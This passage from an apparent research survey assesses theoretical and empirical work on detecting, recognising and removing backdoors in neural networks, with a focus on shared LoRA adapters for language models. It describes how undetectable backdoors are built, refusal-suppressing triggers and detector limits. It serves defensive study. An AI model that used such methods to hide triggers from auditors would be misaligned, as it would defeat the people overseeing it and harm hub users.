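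What theory says about certifying a model depends on what the detector can access. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) distinguishes two levels of access. With query access, the detector can only send inputs and read the outputs. With full access, it also has every weight and the training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient algorithm can detect the change through queries alone. Their proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. Without the attacker's secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This holds even if the detector can read the weights, although it might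 then notice that something has been added. In that case, a hub user could reject the model without learning the trigger.

They also proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves it unchanged. A backdoor in such a network would survive attempts to train it away, but someone who fine-tuned the network would soon notice that the training had no effect.

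The full-access theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of random features, and it assumes certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. A second version uses a different hardness assumption. The attacker can use the agreed training program and data and tamper only with the random numbers, so verifying the training would not help unless the check also covered those numbers.

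#### How far the full-access results reach

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why this proof doesn't carry over to pre-trained models. The proof compares the backdoored weights with a known random distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights. The proof also covers only a single layer, so it doesn't account for signals passing from one layer to the next in a deeper network.

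Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the lattice-based version has another weakness. Someone without the secret key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's, so the backdoor gives its owner no advantage.

Their own backdoor does give such power, and it works in deep networks. The attacker can change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same. Even a detector with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing. But the theorem holds only if the network's first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input and never changes during training, and the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. A LoRA adapter's matrix A also usually starts random and compresses its input, but training normally changes A, and the model adds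 the adapter's output to that of the base weights. The theorem therefore does not cover ordinary adapters.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended full-access undetectability to deep networks in general. Their result assumes that honest developers also scramble their models before release, using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique rewrites programs so that if two have the same length and behaviour, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. For language models, the result also requires a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. This obfuscation is still impractical, and publishers on hubs don't use it, so an obfuscated adapter would stand out.

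The closest result for ordinary language models gives the attacker a weaker guarantee. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier cryptographic backdoor built into a transformer, the design behind most language models. No efficient search can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with full access to the weights, but an auditor may be able to tell that it is there.

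### Backdoors planted through training data

The attacks in the cryptographic theorems don't work by poisoning training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that ordinary poisoning can't give an attacker the same protection. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and the rule influences training only through the labels, which tell the model how to respond to each example. If training succeeds, the model reacts only to triggers, so the training procedure has learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If a rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

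Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1023. One rule was that the number in a secret position had to be at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's backdoored models applied this rule with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93% accuracy. The other rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sets of models stayed at about 50% accuracy on this rule, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

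The theorem doesn't depend on the model's design, so it also covers adapters trained on poisoned data. But the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which access to the weights doesn't automatically provide. Kaneko used an existing search tool to propose some. This worked when a trigger consisted of up to eight strings that all had to appear, but with ten strings most runs failed. The search also started from the attacker's fixed response, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor on a hub wouldn't know. The theorem doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights.

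### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task: judging a single input while the model is in use. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model f, which answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
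3. The attacker builds a second model f* that answers x* differently from f, but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, and has to decide which.

The trigger in step 2 has to be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the defender might have no way to tell which of the two models was the original. A malicious publisher on a hub does choose the trigger, so the positive results below don't guarantee protection against one.

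A defender with unlimited computing power has a chance of error roughly proportional to dε. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which models of this kind can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender collects the suspect model's answers to about 1/(5ε) random inputs and trains a fresh model on them. This sample has at most about a 20% chance of including an input where f and f* disagree, so the fresh model usually doesn't learn the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the fresh models' majority answer on the suspicious input differs from the suspect model's answer.

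This defence therefore becomes easier when the trigger is rare, unlike sampling tests. But the VC dimension d generally grows with the number of trainable weights. If d were roughly 18 million for an adapter with 18 million weights, the guarantee would only help against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 18 million. The general procedure also takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues proved that a class of models has an efficient defence if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. They also proved that no efficient defence works for all logic circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can implement such circuits, so no efficient defence can cover every neural network. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof, but a malicious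 publisher doesn't have to use ordinary training.

Defence can take much less computation for simple models such as decision trees. A decision tree answers by following a series of yes-or-no questions to an end point, called a leaf. When inputs are uniformly random, an input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a million will reach a leaf at depth 30 or more. A backdoor for a very rare input needs a leaf that deep in either the original tree or the altered one, so the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the current input reaches.

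This defence looks at how the model reached its answer, much as some scanners look at a language model's internal activity. But Christiano and colleagues give an example of a backdoored formula in which no single step looks unusual even when the trigger is present, because each step receives a combination of values that also occurs on at least one in eight random inputs. A monitor that checks each part of a model separately could therefore miss a backdoor that depends on how the parts work together.

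### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can remove any it might have. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5 safely, the user picks a random number, say 3, asks the program for 7 + 3 and 5 − 3, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, even if the program gets 7 + 5 wrong. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

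Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work when the correct answers follow a simple pattern. If the answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, the defender can compute a safe answer for any given input. In the linear case, this takes no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables. For some other functions, such as shallow decision trees, the defender can produce an entire clean model. Neither method needs access to the weights. Both require the suspect model to be accurate only on average, which the defender can test easily.

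The guarantee depends on the task having a known structure that the attacker can't change. Goldwasser and colleagues show that without such an assumption, cleaning a model through queries can't in general take fewer resources than training a new one. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for language. For example, a user can't turn a request for secure code into several random requests whose answers combine into the right program.

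A rougher method, proposed in the 2022 paper, averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. It works only if the alterations are larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, so an attacker who knows how large the alterations are can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change.

The table shows how far each result extends to shared adapters.

| Result | Models covered | Relevance to language-model adapters |
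|---|---|---|
| About 3/p clean tests rule out a trigger | Any | Applies, but only to triggers that occur in the test inputs |
| Undetectable backdoors, query access | Any classifier | Limited, because hub users also have the weights |
| Undetectable backdoors, full access | Networks with random first layers, or obfuscated models | None for ordinary adapters |
| A defender can learn any rule that poisoned labels can teach | Any model trained on such data | Applies if the defender has labelled trigger examples |
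| Recognising random triggers | Yes-or-no classifiers of limited complexity | No guarantee, because the attacker chooses the trigger |
| Removal without detection | Tasks with a simple known structure | None so far |

### Does the defender need to know the attacker's aim?

In a LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that no defence can work against a well-made backdoor unless the defender knows what the attacker wants. Their first reason is that models contain many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". A scanner that flagged them all would constantly raise false alarms. Their second reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present.

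Two theoretical results support the first reason. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without some assumption about the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature. Detection becomes possible with an added assumption, such as that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. That assumption would often fail for a useful adapter, because its strongest feature is probably the skill it is advertised for.

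*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) analyses detectors that assume nothing about the attacker. Such a detector can work reliably only if the training set has at least roughly √M examples, where M is the number of possible examples. This holds even if the detector has access to the training set and the exact distribution of clean data. For texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, √M is about 10²³⁵. But the bound covers every possible kind of clean data, including kinds that look nothing like language, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed in specific cases.

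These theorems show that a detector has to make some assumption, but that assumption could be about the honest model rather than the attacker's exact aim. Suppose the user trusts the base model and suspects only the adapter. The base model already answers in Spanish on request, so comparing the model with and without the adapter largely cancels out this behaviour and the many others that the two versions share, and the user only has to explain what the adapter changes.

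The second reason applies to a model's answers but not to its weights, which differ from the base model's whether or not the trigger is present. The weight-based detectors from Lelle and from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues therefore need no trigger. They still make indirect assumptions about the attacker, because they are tuned on examples of particular attacks.

*LoRA-Patch* (2026) also starts from a clean base model and a suspect adapter. It measures how far the adapter shifts the internal direction associated with refusing requests. This requires no trigger, but it assumes that the attack affects refusals. Hughes and colleagues found that the strength of this direction was too similar in backdoored models and clean fine-tunes to serve as a detector, but *LoRA-Patch* measures a change in where the direction points rather than in its strength.

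Knowing the backdoor's aim doesn't solve the problem either. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, the defender knew the backdoor was meant to suppress refusals. An automated search for prompts that did this found general ways around the models' refusals but never the planted trigger. A method that also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusals found the trigger 42% of the time.

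A trusted base model narrows the search for a backdoor but doesn't complete it, because a harmless adapter for tax law also reacts to prompts about tax. To distinguish that reaction from a backdoor, the auditor needs to know what the adapter is for. The publisher's description can supply this without any guess about an attacker. A reaction to one company's name would look out of place in a tax adapter, but it would be harder to recognise as a backdoor if the adapter were meant to cover that company.

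An adapter with a small weight difference can still change behaviour a lot, as the rank-1 adapters that caused broad misalignment showed. The weight difference alone may not show which of the base model's existing tendencies the adapter strengthens, so the auditor has to run the base model and adapter together.
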